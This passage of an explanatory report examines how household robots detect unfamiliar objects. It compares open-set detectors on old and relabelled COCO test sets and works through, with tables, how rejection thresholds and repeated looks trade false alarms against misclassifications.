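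PROB's own features gave worse results than SigLIP's, even though a linear classifier could separate unknown objects from background better with PROB's. Similarity scores, like the distance scores described earlier, use every feature, not just the useful ones.

The filter also needs labelled examples of unknown objects, about 8,000 boxes for PROB. A robot owner couldn't supply that many, but a manufacturer could collect them from many homes.

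### Unlabelled objects in the test pictures

A box that matches no labelled object may still contain an object. If PROB correctly marks a potato ricer as unknown, the test counts this as a false alarm, because COCO has no label for ricers. DualMem may then store the ricer among its background examples and learn to filter out similar objects. The share of "unknown" reports that fall on bare background is therefore lower than the 46% to 67% in the table, though nobody knows by how much. Missing labels don't explain the 19% to 24% of reports that marked known objects as unknown.

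*Beyond Known Objects* shows how much missing labels can matter. It starts from COCO-Mixed, a set of 897 photographs that *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) had already relabelled to include unknown objects. That set originally had 2,533 unknown objects for a detector with 20 known classes, but only 433 remained unknown when all 80 COCO classes were known.

COCO-Open, the new paper's dataset, leaves out a few ambiguous pictures, such as one of a bowl of soup in which each vegetable might count as an object. One person labelled everything else that was clearly an object, and a second checked the labels. The dataset has 890 pictures and 1,853 unknown objects. The table compares detectors on the two versions.

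| Detector | Open-set errors, old labels | New labels | Recall of unknown objects, old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 1,296 | 3,755 | 17.8% | 13.5% |
| CAT | 1,343 | 4,131 | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| PROB | 770 | 1,855 | 46.9% | 37.6% |
| HypOW | 326 | 881 | 48.7% | 37.5% |
| NAN-SPOT | 104 | 308 | 48.1% | 39.2% |

With the new labels, the number of open-set errors counted rose by a factor of 2.4 to 3.1, although the detectors were the same and the pictures had hardly changed. More than half of these errors had been hidden by the old labels. The number of labelled unknown objects rose more, by a factor of 4.3, so there were fewer errors per object. Recall also fell. The newly labelled objects were apparently harder to notice, and the detectors often drew no box around them.

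The detectors' ranking by open-set errors stayed the same. This suggests that tests with incomplete labels can still show which method is better, even when their error counts are far too low. The counts matter more than the ranking to a robot builder who wants to know how often a robot will misname something.

NAN-SPOT, the paper's own method, made the fewest errors. It adds a small objectness estimator to an existing detector. The estimator uses the detector's confidence, the size and position of the box, and the average strength of the active features. It takes only minutes to train on a few hundred pictures but, like DualMem, it needs pictures in which someone has labelled unknown objects.

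### No error rate from a lived-in home

None of the robot tests described here measured open-set errors in an occupied home. The robots worked at tables, on a university campus, in a competition and in a space where researchers had laid out the objects. The 2018 experiment with dropout sampling used computer-rendered rooms, and AnomNOVIC had learned the appearance of one table.

Related research has also concentrated on settings other than homes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 datasets for evaluating detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Eight are for driving, eight for industry, three for medical scans and two for remote sensing.

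Simulated homes are easier to set up than real ones. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday scenarios, and found that the models often failed to understand their environment. That problem is broader than misclassifying unfamiliar objects, and the researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results don't show how often a robot would misclassify one.

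Researchers testing a robot in real homes would have to label every object it passed, including those it ignored. Otherwise they would undercount errors, as happened with the old COCO-Mixed labels. The trial would also have to last for weeks, because a home's unknown objects aren't a random sample. For example, the same cat may sleep on the same sofa every afternoon and cause the same error each time.

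### What a threshold costs

Without such a trial, the effects of a threshold can only be estimated from assumed numbers. Suppose a robot judges 2,000 objects in a month, 100 of them unknown. Its threshold accepts 95% of known objects and 60% of unknown ones, which is close to the average for the ImageNet classifiers described earlier.

The robot accepts 1,805 of the 1,900 known objects and rejects 95. It accepts 60 of the 100 unknown objects under a known name and rejects 40. Each rejection raises an alarm, so 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are correct. An owner who gets a message for each alarm might soon stop reading them, because seven in ten would concern a known object such as a cushion, bag or shoe. Of the objects the robot accepts, 97% are known, but the other 60 are open-set errors.

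The next table shows what other thresholds would do, assuming that the scores of known and unknown objects follow bell curves of equal width.

| Known objects accepted | Known objects rejected | Unknown objects accepted | Alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 | 82 | 37 | 49% |
| 95% | 95 | 60 | 135 | 30% |
| 80% | 380 | 29 | 451 | 16% |

Going from 95% to 80% prevents 31 open-set errors but leaves 285 more known objects on the floor. That is worthwhile only if one open-set error is more than about nine times as bad as an unnecessary rejection. Most owners would accept the exchange to keep the robot from misclassifying a cat, but probably not to keep a folded towel out of the cushion basket. A robot could therefore use a stricter threshold for lifting or pushing an object than for recording its name on a map.

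Even a robot that detected every unknown object would still raise many false alarms. If it accepted only 20% of unknown objects as known at the 95% threshold, 80 of its 175 alarms would be correct. If it detected all 100 unknown objects, 100 of its 195 alarms would be correct, because it would still reject 95 known ones. The share of correct alarms would be lower if unknown objects were rarer. With 20 unknown objects among the 2,000 and the original 60% error rate, only 8 of 107 alarms would be correct.

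The calculation also assumes that the threshold still accepts 95% of known objects in the home. If poor light and half-hidden objects reduced this to 85%, the robot would reject 285 known objects. If it still rejected 40 unfamiliar objects, only 12% of its rejections would be correct.

### Looking again from another angle

A robot can move and take another picture, which a classifier tested on single photographs cannot do. How much this helps depends on how the robot combines the two results and on whether the errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that the first result gives no information about the second, and a correlation of 1 means that the two results always agree. If the robot accepts a kind of object with probability p at each look, the chance that it accepts the object both times is

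p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation. For an unknown object with p = 0.6, the chance is 36% if the errors are independent and 48% if the correlation is 0.5. The table applies this to the 2,000 objects, with the same correlation for known and unknown ones.

| Rule | Correlation | Known objects rejected | Unknown objects accepted | Alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
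| One look | – | 95 | 60 | 135 | 30% |
| Reject if either look rejects | 0 | 185 | 36 | 249 | 26% |
| Reject if either look rejects | 0.5 | 140 | 48 | 192 | 27% |
| Reject only if both looks reject | 0 | 5 | 84 | 21 | 76% |
| Reject only if both looks reject | 0.5 | 50 | 72 | 78 | 36% |

With a correlation of 1, both rules give the same result as a single look. With lower correlations, each rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If rejection requires both looks, the robot has to look again only at the 135 objects it first rejected, which takes about 11 minutes a month at five seconds each. If either look is enough to reject an object, the robot has to look again at the 1,865 objects it first accepted, which takes more than two and a half hours.

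In a real home, the correlation probably differs between known and unknown objects. A step to the side may reveal the rest of a half-hidden bag, so errors on known objects could be nearly independent. But if the network classifies a cat as a cushion from every side, changing the angle won't expose the mistake. Suppose the correlation is 0 for known objects and 0.8 for unknown ones, and the robot rejects an object only when both looks flag it as unknown. It then raises 40 alarms, of which 35 are right, but accepts 65 unknown objects. The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but adds five open-set errors.

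Instead of choosing between the rules, the robot can average the two scores and reset the threshold so that it still accepts 95% of known objects. Under the bell-curve assumption, it then accepts 37 unknown objects if the scores are independent and 52 if their correlation is 0.5. More looks soon add little. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of looks would leave 37 errors, the same as two independent looks.

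None of the studies described here measured this correlation for household objects. OCID would be a good place to start, because it has labelled pictures of every scene from two viewpoints. Researchers could leave some of its classes out of training and count how often a detector assigns the same unknown object a known class in both views.
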